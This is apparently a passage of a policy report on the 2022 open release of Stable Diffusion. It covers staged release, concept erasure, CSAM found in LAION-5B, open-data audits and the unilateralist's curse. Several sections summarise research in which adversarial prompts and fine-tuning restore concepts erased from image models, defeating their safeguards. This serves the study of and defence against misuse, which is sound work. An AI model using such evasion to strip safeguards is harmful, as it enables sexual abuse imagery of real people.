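X restricted the image feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January, and X added technical blocks by 14 January. Ofcom welcomed the new measures but kept the case open. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing people in images. Reuters found that Grok made sexualised pictures even after users said the subjects did not consent, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. By October, the company had stopped British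 users of the Grok app from generating pornography, and Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not reached even a provisional finding.

The correction was late and incomplete, and it could not remove pictures that people had already saved. But the company could change the service for everyone at once, and under pressure it did so within about two weeks. Stability AI could not do this with version 1.x. Releasing version 2.0 was the closest it could come to a correction, and people kept using 1.x.

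Closed access in August 2022 would probably have prevented most abuse of Stable Diffusion if Stability AI had enforced its rules as OpenAI did. The company could have offered the model only through DreamStudio, which it already had. The protection would have lasted until another group published a comparable model, and the public would have lost whatever it gained from having the weights.

### Releasing the model in stages

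A developer can open access to a model in stages instead of choosing between a closed service and a full release. Kamachee and colleagues describe a sequence in which people first use the model on the developer's computers, then fine-tune it there, and later receive some of its parts while the developer keeps the rest. At each stage, the developer can see how people misuse the model and improve its safeguards before giving up control.

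Stable Diffusion also went to researchers before the public, but the researchers received the weights themselves, and once the weights leaked, the developers could no longer halt the release. The 12 days between the research and public releases were too short to learn much about misuse anyway.

Stability AI could have learned about the main danger before publishing anything if it had kept the model on its own website for longer. If it had offered fine-tuning with DreamBooth as a service that autumn, it could have seen users uploading photographs of real people and requesting sexual pictures of them.

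Staged release would have delayed artists and researchers who wanted the weights, and hosting a model costs money. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that it may burden small developers and academics more than large companies. It also works only if the developer is willing to hold back the weights when it finds a serious problem. Of the ten open video models Kamachee and colleagues examined, none has a technical report that mentions staged release or describes testing how the model behaves after someone has fine-tuned it for abuse.

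### Removing an ability after training

Developers can also try to remove an ability from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning or concept erasure. They train the model a little further so that it no longer draws a certain thing on request, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Because this changes the model's weights, a user cannot simply switch it off, as they can with a separate safety classifier.

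*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares several of these methods and finds that all suppress nudity under ordinary prompts, but most become much weaker under deliberate attack. In one of its tests with everyday objects, such as churches and parachutes, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the object in response to 86 per cent of ordinary prompts. One removal method reduced this to 16 per cent, but attacks brought the object back in 30 to 68 per cent of cases. A stronger method kept the rate at 8 per cent or less under all the attacks, with slightly worse picture quality.

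An open model's safeguards also have to withstand retraining. Most methods do this poorly, because a small amount of fine-tuning can restore what the developer removed, according to Kamachee and colleagues' review of the research. The review also describes newer methods that withstand more fine-tuning. With one from 2025, a model resisted substantial fine-tuning on sexual images and could still learn harmless subjects. This is encouraging, but such tests cover only the attacks the researchers tried, and someone abusing a downloaded model has unlimited time to try others.

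In 2026 Kale and colleagues still listed resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an open problem. They found few defences against fine-tuning with adapters, and hardly any work on models that could be fine-tuned on images of children or on adult sexual content, but not on both together. Such a model would be meant to block CSAM while still letting an illustrator, for example, adapt it for children's books.

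None of this was ready in August 2022, so it would be unfair to blame the developers for leaving it out. Even now, a developer would struggle to show that these methods work against CSAM. Many of them require training on the material the model is supposed to resist, which developers are generally not allowed to possess. In the United States, only law enforcement is allowed to generate such material to test a model, and Kale and colleagues point out that police forces may lack the money or expertise to do so.

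## What users, researchers and auditors gained from openness

A use of Stable Diffusion counts in favour of the release only if people could not have done much the same thing with DALL-E, Midjourney or an open model published a few months later.

### How many people used it

In October 2022, eight weeks after the public release, Stability AI (2022) announced that DreamStudio had well over a million registered users, who had made more than 170 million images. It also said that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded the model. These figures come from a press release about a $101 million investment in the company, so Stability AI had a reason to present them favourably.

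The DreamStudio figures are also poor evidence for the benefits of openness, because the website would have worked just as well with private weights. The 200,000 developers are more relevant because they needed the weights themselves.

The Decoder reported that Mostaque claimed more than ten million daily users across all channels, shortly after OpenAI announced a million users for DALL-E 2. He must have estimated much of this, since nobody can count people who run a model at home.

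By March 2024, Stability AI was claiming 150 million downloads in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. That total covers all its models, including language models, and may include repeat downloads by the same person. The company also counted 1,417 outside developers who had published 2,036 adapted versions of SDXL, its 2023 image model, on Hugging Face. These developers could not have produced and published their versions without the model's weights.

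The claim that Stable Diffusion models produced up to 80 per cent of all AI images has the weakest basis. Stability AI took it from *People Are Creating an Average of 34 Million Images Per Day*, published in Everypixel Journal by a company that deals in stock images. Everypixel estimated that people had made about 15.5 billion AI images by August 2023, 12.59 billion of them with Stable Diffusion. It attributed more than 11 billion of those to models shared on three websites. Nobody records how many images people make with those models, so Everypixel estimated the number from usage patterns for Midjourney, a different product, and adjusted the result using download figures from one of the sites. It acknowledged that the true volume was "really hard to estimate".

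The share depends heavily on that one guess:

| Images made with models from the three sites | Stable Diffusion's share of all AI images |
|---|---|
| 11 billion, as Everypixel estimated | 81% |
| 5.5 billion | 71% |
| 2.2 billion | 57% |
| None | 36% |

Stable Diffusion was among the most widely used image generators in 2023, and perhaps the most used, but the evidence doesn't support a precise share. Even a reliable share wouldn't measure the benefit, because many users would have been nearly as happy with Midjourney's results. They gained free use, privacy and freedom from a company's rules. These matter to an artist who works with nudes or a student who can't afford a subscription, but people who wanted to make abusive images valued them too.

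### Research that used the model

ControlNet is probably the clearest example of an advance that needed the weights. Composition is hard to describe in a written prompt, and users often have to try many times before a figure stands where they want it. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets users add a picture as a guide, such as a rough sketch, a posed stick figure or a map of how far away each object is.

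Their method leaves the original network unchanged and trains a copy of about half of it to read the guide picture. For each block of the network that they copied, the output becomes

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ′))

Here x is the block's normal input, Θ its original weights, Θ′ the weights of the copy and c the guide picture in numerical form. Z₁ and Z₂ are small connecting layers whose weights start at zero. The second term is therefore zero at the start of training, and the model produces the same images as before. The copy gains influence gradually, so a small training set does not ruin what the original learned from billions of images.

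Stability AI trained its own depth-guided version of Stable Diffusion 2 on a large cluster, using thousands of processor-hours and more than 12 million images. Zhang and colleagues trained a ControlNet for the same task in five days, using 200,000 images and one gaming graphics card. They then showed 12 people examples from both models and asked them which model had made each of 200 new pictures. The participants were right 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

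An outsider could not have developed ControlNet through a website that returns only finished pictures, because the method connects to the inside of the network. A closed laboratory could have, just as Google's researchers developed the fine-tuning method DreamBooth with their private Imagen model. Outsiders could also experiment on weaker models, such as OpenAI's GLIDE, which an earlier method called PITI was built on. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods, people ranked PITI's pictures far below ControlNet's. Some of that difference is due to the method, but a good base model clearly helped.

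The weights mattered less for another well-known study, which tested whether image generators store copies of their training pictures. For *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 images that appeared especially often in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption. Pictures made from one caption normally differ, so when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the team suspected a stored copy and compared them with the training images. They found 109 near-copies among 175 million generated pictures. In 58 per cent of these, the main subject was a recognisable person.

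Several of the researchers worked at Google, so they could run the same test on Imagen, the company's closed model. They recovered 23 of its 1,000 most repeated training images. This is a much higher rate than for Stable Diffusion, but the comparison is unfair because they tested Stable Diffusion on a far larger and less repetitive set of images. They also tried images that looked unlike the rest of the training data, and recovered 3 of 500 from Imagen and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion, which suggests that Imagen memorised more.

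Nasr and colleagues only had to send prompts and look at the results, so in principle they could have used a closed service. But at OpenAI's 2022 DALL-E prices, generating 175 million pictures would have cost about $5.7 million. The team also needed the training images to confirm a match. Anyone could check the Stable Diffusion results against LAION's index, but the researchers could not show readers the copies they had found in Imagen, because Google kept its data private.

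The results later helped people investigate closed models. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) tests a way to tell from outside whether a company trained a generator on a given picture. Its test images include 74 that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had apparently memorised and ten that Midjourney had. Such a test could help artists who suspect a company of using their work.

Work on removing concepts from a finished model also relied on Stable Diffusion. The method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) needs only the name of whatever the developer wants to remove, such as nudity or a living artist's style. It works like classifier-free guidance in reverse. The original model predicts the noise in a picture with and without the concept in the prompt, and the difference between the two predictions points towards the concept. Further training then teaches the model to go the opposite way:

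new prediction = ε̂(zₜ, t) − η × [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t)]

In this formula, c is the concept and η sets how strongly the model avoids it. The method suppressed sexual images about as well as training on censored data. The paper introducing it stated that users could not get round it even with access to the weights.

Later attacks on such methods showed that this was too optimistic, but outsiders could discover the weaknesses because they had the weights too. They also kept improving the methods. *ACE* (2025), which proposes a method of its own, reports that one successor can remove 100 concepts at once but that more robust methods are still needed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes others that edit the text encoder, the part of the model that reads the prompt, so that developers can transfer the change to other models with the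 same encoder.

Much of the research on erasing abilities from a model's weights addresses a problem that open release made worse, so it would be generous to count all of it as a benefit of the release. A company with a closed service has less need for erasure because it can block requests and check finished pictures. The research still has some independent value, because other open models would have needed the same protection.

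The August release probably brought this kind of research forward by roughly six to eight months, as it did everything else. Later researchers built on that head start. Zhang and colleagues published ControlNet in February 2023, about when a replacement for Stable Diffusion might first have appeared. Without the release, they would probably have done similar work later that year.

### What outsiders found in LAION's data

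Outsiders began examining LAION's collections before Stable Diffusion came out. In October 2021, about two months after LAION-400M was released, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe published a study of it, *Multimodal datasets*. They reported pornography, depictions of rape, racist slurs and demeaning stereotypes. Ordinary search terms, including words for women of particular nationalities, brought up sexual images. Google gave a very similar description of LAION-400M among its reasons for holding back Imagen the following May, so the audit may have influenced that decision.

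Birhane and several colleagues returned to the subject in 2023 with *Into the LAION's Den*, which compared LAION-400M with the English part of LAION-5B. They ran samples of the captions through software that detects hateful language, and found that the rate of such language was nearly 12 per cent higher in the larger dataset. They also found that LAION's safety scores missed some hateful captions on harmless pictures, because the scores rated only the pictures.

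Soon after Stable Diffusion's release, Andy Baio and Simon Willison built a public browser for 12 million of its training images. It showed which artists, celebrities and websites appeared most often (80 Level, *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion’s AI*). Artists could search it for their own names, although it covered only about half a per cent of the images with English captions.

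Nobody had yet measured how much CSAM the data contained. People in the field had mentioned suspicious captions, and LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility on Discord as early as 2021, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. But volunteers can't lawfully search for such images to count them.

### The Stanford report

David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began investigating LAION-5B in September 2023, after his group received a report of suspicious material. In an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), he explained that his team sent links from the dataset to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture, reduces it to a kind of fingerprint and compares that with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The fingerprint still matches after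 small changes to the picture. The team did not download or view the images.

The service accepted about five links a second by default, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. The team therefore concentrated on the images most likely to be illegal. They sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally look at such material, and used the confirmed cases to select further candidates. They also used a classifier made by Thorn to look for abuse images that were not yet in any database, and compared exact file fingerprints with a list from NCMEC, the American reporting centre.

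Thiel published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* on 20 December 2023. The study covered more than 32 million entries, about half a per cent of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). The study found 3,226 suspected items of CSAM, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

Both figures are probably too low. Databases of known material are incomplete, as IT World Canada noted in its summary of the report, and many pictures had disappeared from the web since LAION collected the links. Thiel told Hendrix that about 30 per cent of the links his team checked were dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate, the 1,008 confirmed items would be what remained of about 1,440. Thiel expected them to have disappeared faster, and guessed that the true number was two to five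 times what he had found.

Thiel thought LAION could have avoided most of this by working with a child-protection organisation while collecting the links, which would have let it remove every image already known to those organisations. Instead, LAION used CLIP to check images against its own list of words. The list included legal terms such as "underaged", which work poorly with CLIP because it was trained on captions.

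### What the finding means for the models

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* presents the result as proof that popular models were trained directly on CSAM. This is almost certainly true of the first versions of Stable Diffusion, but they were probably trained on few of these images. LAION later checked its data against lists of known material. For the two lists with the most matches, 41 and 46 per cent of the matches were in the English part of the dataset, which Stable Diffusion's developers used first. They trained on about 485 million images in that stage, roughly a fifth of the English part. Given some 2,200 suspect links in the whole dataset, the first stage would have included around 200 such images, plus any that remained in the later selections. If the true number in the dataset was five times as high, the estimate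 rises to about 1,000, or one image in nearly 500,000.

Because their share is so small, these images are unlikely to be the main reason people could use the models to generate CSAM. The models could combine concepts learned from lawful pictures. Thiel accepts this in a passage of the report quoted by 404 Media, but writes that the illegal images probably "still exert influence". Thiel also worries that repeated copies may strengthen a model's memory of particular victims. Work by Nasr and colleagues supports that concern, since nearly all the images they recovered from Stable Diffusion appeared at least 100 times in its training data.

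LAION was distributing links to images of child abuse, and anyone who downloaded the dataset's pictures to train a model acquired copies. This harmed the children in those images, in addition to the harm from the images' effect on the model.

Thiel told Hendrix that LAION's classifier had flagged most of the confirmed material as sexual. A developer who left out every image it scored highly, as Stability AI did for version 2.0, would therefore have avoided most of that material without knowing it was there.

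### The cleaned dataset

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out, describing this as a temporary step taken "in an abundance of caution". It later complained that it had heard of the findings from a Bloomberg reporter only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. This is a fair complaint, because security researchers normally warn the people responsible first so that they can fix a fault before others exploit it. However, Thiel said the person who contacted Stanford had already tried and failed to get action taken.

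If LAION had removed only the illegal links from its public dataset, anyone with the old version could have compared the two and obtained a list of links to CSAM. To prevent this, LAION (2024) also removed tens of millions of other entries. Even in the less strict of its two new versions, which removes about 65 million entries, only about one in 29,000 of the removed entries is a suspect link.

LAION released Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, after eight months of work with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian centre and Stanford. LAION compared its data with 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links from the two child-protection bodies, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including all 1,008 from the Stanford report.

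| Count | Items | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Stanford | 3,226 | Known and possible new material |
| Confirmed by outside checks | 1,008 | Images still online in late 2023 |
| Removed by LAION | 2,236 | Matches with lists of known material, including dead links |

LAION overstated its finding when it called 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to illegal images and said this refuted claims of many thousands. It matched exact fingerprints, which fail if a website has resized a picture or saved it again, and no list of fingerprints covers abuse that child-protection bodies have yet to discover. Of the 3,114 fingerprints Thiel supplied, 1,714 matched, so if all of them came from images in LAION-5B, exact matching missed 45 per cent. Many of the links are now dead, so fewer than 2,236 may well still lead to illegal images, but more than that could have worked when developers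 trained their models.

The stricter version of Re-LAION-5B also leaves out most sexual images, about 176 million entries in total. LAION's classifier had flagged almost exactly that many in 2022, so LAION could have offered such a version from the start.

LAION also removed links to private photographs of children. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the data, none of them abuse images. It sent LAION 399 links that May. LAION said only some of the links contained private information, but it removed every match.

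Researchers can still do useful work with the data that remains. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, selected 19 million images from the stricter version and used software to write new captions with their parts in a fixed order. Models fine-tuned on these captions followed prompts better than models fine-tuned on the same captions with the parts in random order. The paper also cites an estimate that the original LAION-5B contained 700 million duplicates. Removing duplicates would be a simple way for developers to reduce memorisation.

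### Version 1.5 disappears from one page

Removing links from a dataset does not change a model already trained on the pictures. In his report, Thiel therefore also asked websites to stop offering models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download," he told Fortune (2023). At the end of December he knew of no platform that had done so.

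Runway's page for version 1.5 stayed online for another eight months. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still available, and Runway removed it within days, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The removal came on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION published the cleaned dataset. Runway called it a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained and did not mention child abuse. That may be true, but the timing suggests that Harris's question at least sped up the removal.

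A copy was on Hugging Face by 7 September. In a forum thread about the missing page, a user called aki0327 wanted to download the model for DreamBooth training, and another user replied with a link to the copy. In November 2025, more than a year later, the copy's page still showed a count of 2.36 million, which on Hugging Face normally means downloads in the past month. Automatic downloads inflate such counts, and many of these users will have had harmless purposes, but the withdrawal still had little practical effect.

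### Private training data

Companies' own datasets may have the same problem. Stanford scanned only LAION's data for this report, but Thiel suspected that closed models had the problem too, to varying degrees.

Amazon's 2025 scan of its training data supports him. Amazon (2026) told a US senator that, after excluding false positives, it had confirmed 4,376 cases of CSAM. That is more than four times the number confirmed in LAION-5B, but the rates can't be compared because Amazon did not say exactly how many files it had scanned. Amazon says it removed the material before training. Most of LAION's users could not do the same because they did not know the material was there.

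Outsiders had to rely on Amazon's account for all of this. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, said the volume of reports "begs a lot of questions about where the data is coming from", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). In January 2026, child-safety officials said the company had not told them the source, as Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported. Amazon supplied the available links for the confirmed images by April, when it also corrected the total. If the dataset had been open, a child-protection body could have checked the source and the total itself.

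### Open data and open weights

The audits are a strong argument for letting outsiders examine training data, but a much weaker one for the August release of Stable Diffusion's weights. LAION-5B had been public since March 2022, and Thiel's team did not need the weights to search it. If Stability AI had kept the model on DreamStudio and left the index public, Thiel might still have found the same images, and the company could have replaced the model for every user. The release helped indirectly, because Stable Diffusion's popularity gave people a reason to look closely at LAION's data.

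Even with public access, Stanford reported its findings only after LAION-5B had been available for 21 months. Few people have spent time looking at such datasets, according to Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data. LAION also received far more criticism than developers who had disclosed nothing, and companies may draw the wrong lesson and disclose less. Thiel said that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were safer in some ways but that their developers had revealed less about the training data.

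An alternative is to give data to people who identify themselves. LAION now does this with Re-LAION-5B, which researchers can download after stating their affiliation and agreeing to conditions. Zhang and colleagues, who worked at Stanford, could presumably have obtained Stable Diffusion's weights in the same way, but the hobbyists and small companies who made many of the tools that ordinary users liked could not. Restricted access to weights is also hard to maintain, because a single careless or dishonest recipient can leak them. Stability AI and its partners tried restricting access in August 2022, and the weights leaked within a week.

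## What the case shows about small groups that release first

The groups behind Stable Diffusion were small but had a lot of computing power. Stability AI employed 120 people in November 2022, according to Mercury's *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022), an interview on a financial company's website. It had trained the model on a cluster of 4,000 A100 processors, about 16 times as many as the model card lists for the training run. Mostaque told Mercury that the cluster cost $5 million a month. At that rate, the entire $101 million investment would have paid for about 20 months of computing.

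Safety work takes people and time, and the company was short of both. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that there was "literally no structure in place" and that staff in London switched tasks from day to day. PetaPixel reported that three former employees told Forbes that Amazon had at one point threatened to revoke the company's access. Mostaque said it would have been "weird" for such a company to have a defined business strategy so early, and according to Mercury his worst fear was slowing down. The company would have found it hard to spend months testing the model by deliberately trying to misuse it.

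The investors did not make up for this. They had more than a month to examine the company before the deal closed. They studied its revenue and its Amazon contract, spoke to customers, ran a background check on Mostaque and had their own data scientists reproduce the company's numbers. None of the checks that Mathews and Garfinkle list concerned misuse, although 4chan users had made sexual images of celebrities with the leaked weights a month earlier.

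### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups can each release the same thing, the group with the most favourable opinion of releasing it decides for everyone, because a single release makes it public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this leads to too many releases even if every group wants only what is best for the public. Some groups will misjudge the value of a release, and one that overestimates it can go ahead even if all the others hold back.

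Suppose that a release would do more harm than good, and that each of N groups has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five groups each have an independent 20 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. With ten groups it is 89 per cent. To bring the risk from five groups down to 20 per cent, each would have to cut its chance of error to 4.4 per cent.

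A group should therefore be more cautious when others could also act. Its estimate of the value of acting determines the outcome only when it is the highest, and the highest estimate is usually too high. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, each of two groups should act only if it estimates the value of acting at more than 0.54, on a scale where 1 is the typical size of an error. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1.

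The summer of 2022 partly fits this description. At least four groups had a strong image generator, and three of them (OpenAI, Google and Midjourney) kept their weights private. The partners behind Stable Diffusion released theirs, which made the decision for all four. Nobody could reverse it, which makes the problem worse. Mostaque's reasoning also resembles one of the historical examples Bostrom and colleagues give. In the late 1970s, staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published it. They believed secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny.

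But the groups in 2022 also had their own interests in mind. OpenAI and Midjourney sold access to their models, so they had a reason to keep the weights private even if publishing them was safe. Stability AI needed money and attention, so it had a reason to publish. Google's restraint is better evidence of real concern, because it was not selling access to Imagen. OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version of GLIDE in December 2021 is also better evidence, because it came seven months before OpenAI began selling credits for DALL-E 2.

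The groups' judgements were not independent either, since they read each other's papers. If all five groups in the example make exactly the same mistakes, the risk is 20 per cent, the same as for one group. In reality it would fall between 20 and 67 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the release is a mistake, so it cannot prove that releasing Stable Diffusion was one. If the release did more good than harm, it helped that several groups were able to release such a model. But when others with the same ability have held back, partly for safety reasons, one group's confidence is weak evidence that a release is safe.

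The curse fits events inside the partnership better. In October 2022 Stability AI tried to stop the release of version 1.5, but Runway had already published it. The curse can also help explain the August leak. If each of about 1,000 researchers had a one in 1,000 chance of passing on the weights, the chance of at least one leak would have been 63 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups in this position should share what they know, allow for their own likely error, or defer to a law or a vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. They resumed after a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. A vote among the four groups in 2022 would presumably have gone against release, but at least two of them would have been protecting their sales. Bostrom and colleagues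 recognise that it may be fairer to include everyone affected, which here would have meant the people whose photographs others later abused.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that more conformity might not have improved history, because much progress began with people whose contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, builds on this concession. In the original paper, Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past scholars were often too deferential, whereas science now rewards those who come first. Investors also rewarded Stability AI for being first.

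### Divided responsibility

Each partner did one part of the work and could say that the rest was up to someone else. LAION advised against using its dataset in products, CompVis wrote that products needed additional safety mechanisms, and Stability AI told users that lawful use was their responsibility. Each statement was reasonable on its own, but nobody was responsible for checking that the next party acted on it.

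Casper and colleagues saw this as a general problem, in which responsibility becomes more diffuse as a model spreads. They cited research showing that people had reused datasets released for non-commercial use in work under commercial licences. Models trained on a restricted dataset often carry none of its restrictions.

Inside Stability AI, one person was clearly in charge. Dan Jeffries, briefly an executive there, told Mathews and Garfinkle that Mostaque had often said "the buck stops with me". In public, however, the company was one collaborator among several, and by 2024 it was attributing the early versions to CompVis and Runway. Later corrections were also split among the groups. LAION cleaned its dataset, Runway took down its page and Stability AI filtered its next version, but nobody took charge of how people were using the versions already in circulation.

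Stability AI was in the best position to prevent this because it was paying for the computing. Before training began, it could have insisted on filtered data and a written agreement about who could publish new versions. When julien-c asked about the rights to version 1.5 in October, neither company produced such an agreement. Anyone funding a similar project should decide at the start which organisation can stop a release and which must respond to complaints about abuse.

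### What happened to the company and its researchers

Stability AI's investors had little control either. Coatue could not remove Mostaque in 2023 because he held a majority of the votes. Fortune (2024) reported that he resigned in March 2024, after more quarrels with investors and the departure of many senior staff. He said he would work on the concentration of power in AI. The company survived, and in August 2026 it announced $76 million in new funding from investors including Universal Music, Sony Music and Warner Music.

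The best-known lawsuits against the partners are about copyright. The photo licensing company Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain and the United States for training on its pictures. The High Court in London rejected the copyright claim in November 2025, but an American court allowed most of Getty's claims to proceed in April 2026. In Germany, a photographer sued LAION to have his pictures removed from its dataset. A Hamburg court dismissed the case in September 2024, in a ruling on the copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. None of these cases decides who is responsible when someone uses an open model to abuse a real person.

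Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and Andreas Blattmann, who had all worked under Björn Ommer and later for Stability AI, founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg in 2024 with seven others. When they released their first Flux models that August, they departed from their 2022 approach by offering one version for any use and another for non-commercial use, and keeping the best for paying customers. They kept the main Flux.3 model closed in July 2026 and released a smaller version in October. The company does not disclose where its training images come from, so outsiders cannot audit them as they did LAION's. A funder who pays a small group to work openly therefore cannot count on its researchers to keep doing so once they have a company to run.

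### EleutherAI's language models

EleutherAI had already tried something similar with language models. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3. According to EleutherAI, it published the Pile, a large collection of text, at the end of that year and several models in 2021. In early 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights and was for a time the largest open-source language model.

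EleutherAI gave more specific reasons for release than Mostaque did. It wrote that it took the safety concerns seriously, had discussed the risks and benefits at length, and was "quite certain" that releasing a large model would be good for society, because it would make more safety research possible.

No comparable trade in adapters for generating images of real people grew up around EleutherAI's models. EleutherAI's deliberation may have helped, but the differences between its models and Stable Diffusion probably mattered more. GPT-NeoX-20B had about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3, while Stable Diffusion was comparable to the leading closed image generators. At two bytes per weight, GPT-NeoX-20B takes up 40 gigabytes of memory, too much for a gaming card, whereas Stable Diffusion needed less than 10.

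The possible abuse was different too. Anyone who wants to insult or deceive people can write the text themselves, so a language model mainly saves them time. By contrast, few people could make a realistic sexual picture of a classmate before 2022. LAION and EleutherAI both began with volunteers on Discord, so a funder can learn less from a group's size and style than from what its model lets people do.

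EleutherAI also supported Stable Diffusion's release. Its lead researcher, Stella Biderman, welcomed the project in Stability AI's announcement as a way "to enable scientific access to these emerging technologies". She later co-wrote the paper on video models with Kamachee and colleagues, and in it they criticise the release for lacking effective safeguards against sexual images of real people. A good argument for releasing a language model did not necessarily apply to an image generator.

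### When large companies publish their weights

Small groups went first in 2022 partly because the largest American companies were holding back. Since then, Alibaba has released Wan for video and Qwen-Image for still images, and Tencent and Nvidia have released video models. In October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found ten families of open video generators with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face.

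If a small group releases a model about as good as those already available, it adds little harm, because people who want to misuse such a model already have plenty to choose from. It adds little benefit for the same reason. This changes if the new model can do something the others cannot, such as run on a phone or imitate a person from a single photograph. The developer of the first model has to consider everything people might do with it until a rival appears, while later developers mainly have to consider how their models differ from existing ones, though safeguards still do some good.

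Large companies have not necessarily been more careful. Cui and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the abusive videos on the forum they studied to Alibaba's model, Wan. Of the ten developers that Kamachee and colleagues examined, only four mentioned filtering the training data in their technical reports, each in less than a paragraph. Five developers' licences mentioned non-consensual intimate imagery, but Alibaba's licence for Wan did not. The researchers wrote to all ten for more information and received one brief reply. Alibaba is far larger than Stability AI was, so a shortage of staff cannot be the only reason for weak safeguards.

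### Questions to ask before a release

A developer or funder can ask four questions before a release. The table gives rough answers for three cases.

| Question | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B, early 2022 | An ordinary new image model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is next, and how far behind? | No clear rival, probably six to eight months | Meta, a few months later, with a larger model for researchers | Similar models are already available |
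| Can anyone undo the release? | No | No | No |
| Which misuse needs only this component? | Sexual images of celebrities at once, and of private people after fine-tuning | Little that people could not write themselves | Little that other models do not already allow |
| Can a safer version come first? | Yes, with filtered data or on a website | Possibly, but with less to gain | No, because others are already in use |

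It is hard to know who will release next, because rivals often work in secret. Kakao Brain, for example, published its dataset eight days after Stable Diffusion's release. A developer can still write down a range for how soon a rival will release, and the evidence for it. Mostaque said the chaos was coming anyway, but he also told Mercury, "The only people who can build this are the big tech guys and us." If that was true, and the big companies were keeping their models closed, nobody else was about to release one. Funders should ask early how close rivals are, because a developer who has already decided to publish has a motive to believe that one is close.

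A long lead also gives a developer time to be careful. If the partners had spent three months watching how people used the model on DreamStudio, they would probably still have been first.

A developer should identify the last step of a release that can still be reversed. Giving the weights to 1,000 researchers is close to publishing them, so any testing has to come before that. A dataset release can be only partly undone, as LAION's withdrawal of its index showed.

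Deciding which components to release means considering what an abuser would still need afterward. After LAION published its dataset, someone who wanted to make abusive images still needed expert researchers and hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Once the weights were public, that person needed only a suitable home computer, a few photographs and fine-tuning software, which other people released within weeks. The developers could therefore have had good reasons to publish the method and the dataset but hold back the weights. They should also have tested what the model could do after fine-tuning, since others were bound to try it.

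A small group can sometimes do good by releasing a safer version first. Casper and colleagues generally wanted researchers to stop advancing risky capabilities, but they made an exception for cases where progress is inevitable within a certain time and the only choice is between a more dangerous model and a less dangerous one. A filtered Stable Diffusion might have qualified, because many people would probably have built their tools around it.

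If rivals are far behind, the release can't be undone, and people would need little beyond the model to commit serious abuse, the developer should delay or release something safer. If similar models are already available, a funder can worry less about harm and ask whether the project is worth the money.

### Whether the questions favour large companies

Questions like these may help the companies that are already ahead. OpenAI and Google can pay for testers, lawyers and months of hosting more easily than a small group can. A delay in 2022 would also have left the public dependent on closed services for longer. Mostaque wanted to avoid that dependence, and complained in the Taipei Times column about "self-appointed people in Palo Alto". Casper and colleagues partly agreed with him, writing that nobody should trust a few people like Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and DeepMind,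 to control extremely powerful AI on everyone's behalf.

But Mostaque was self-appointed too. The public had no more say in his decision than in OpenAI's, and his was irreversible.

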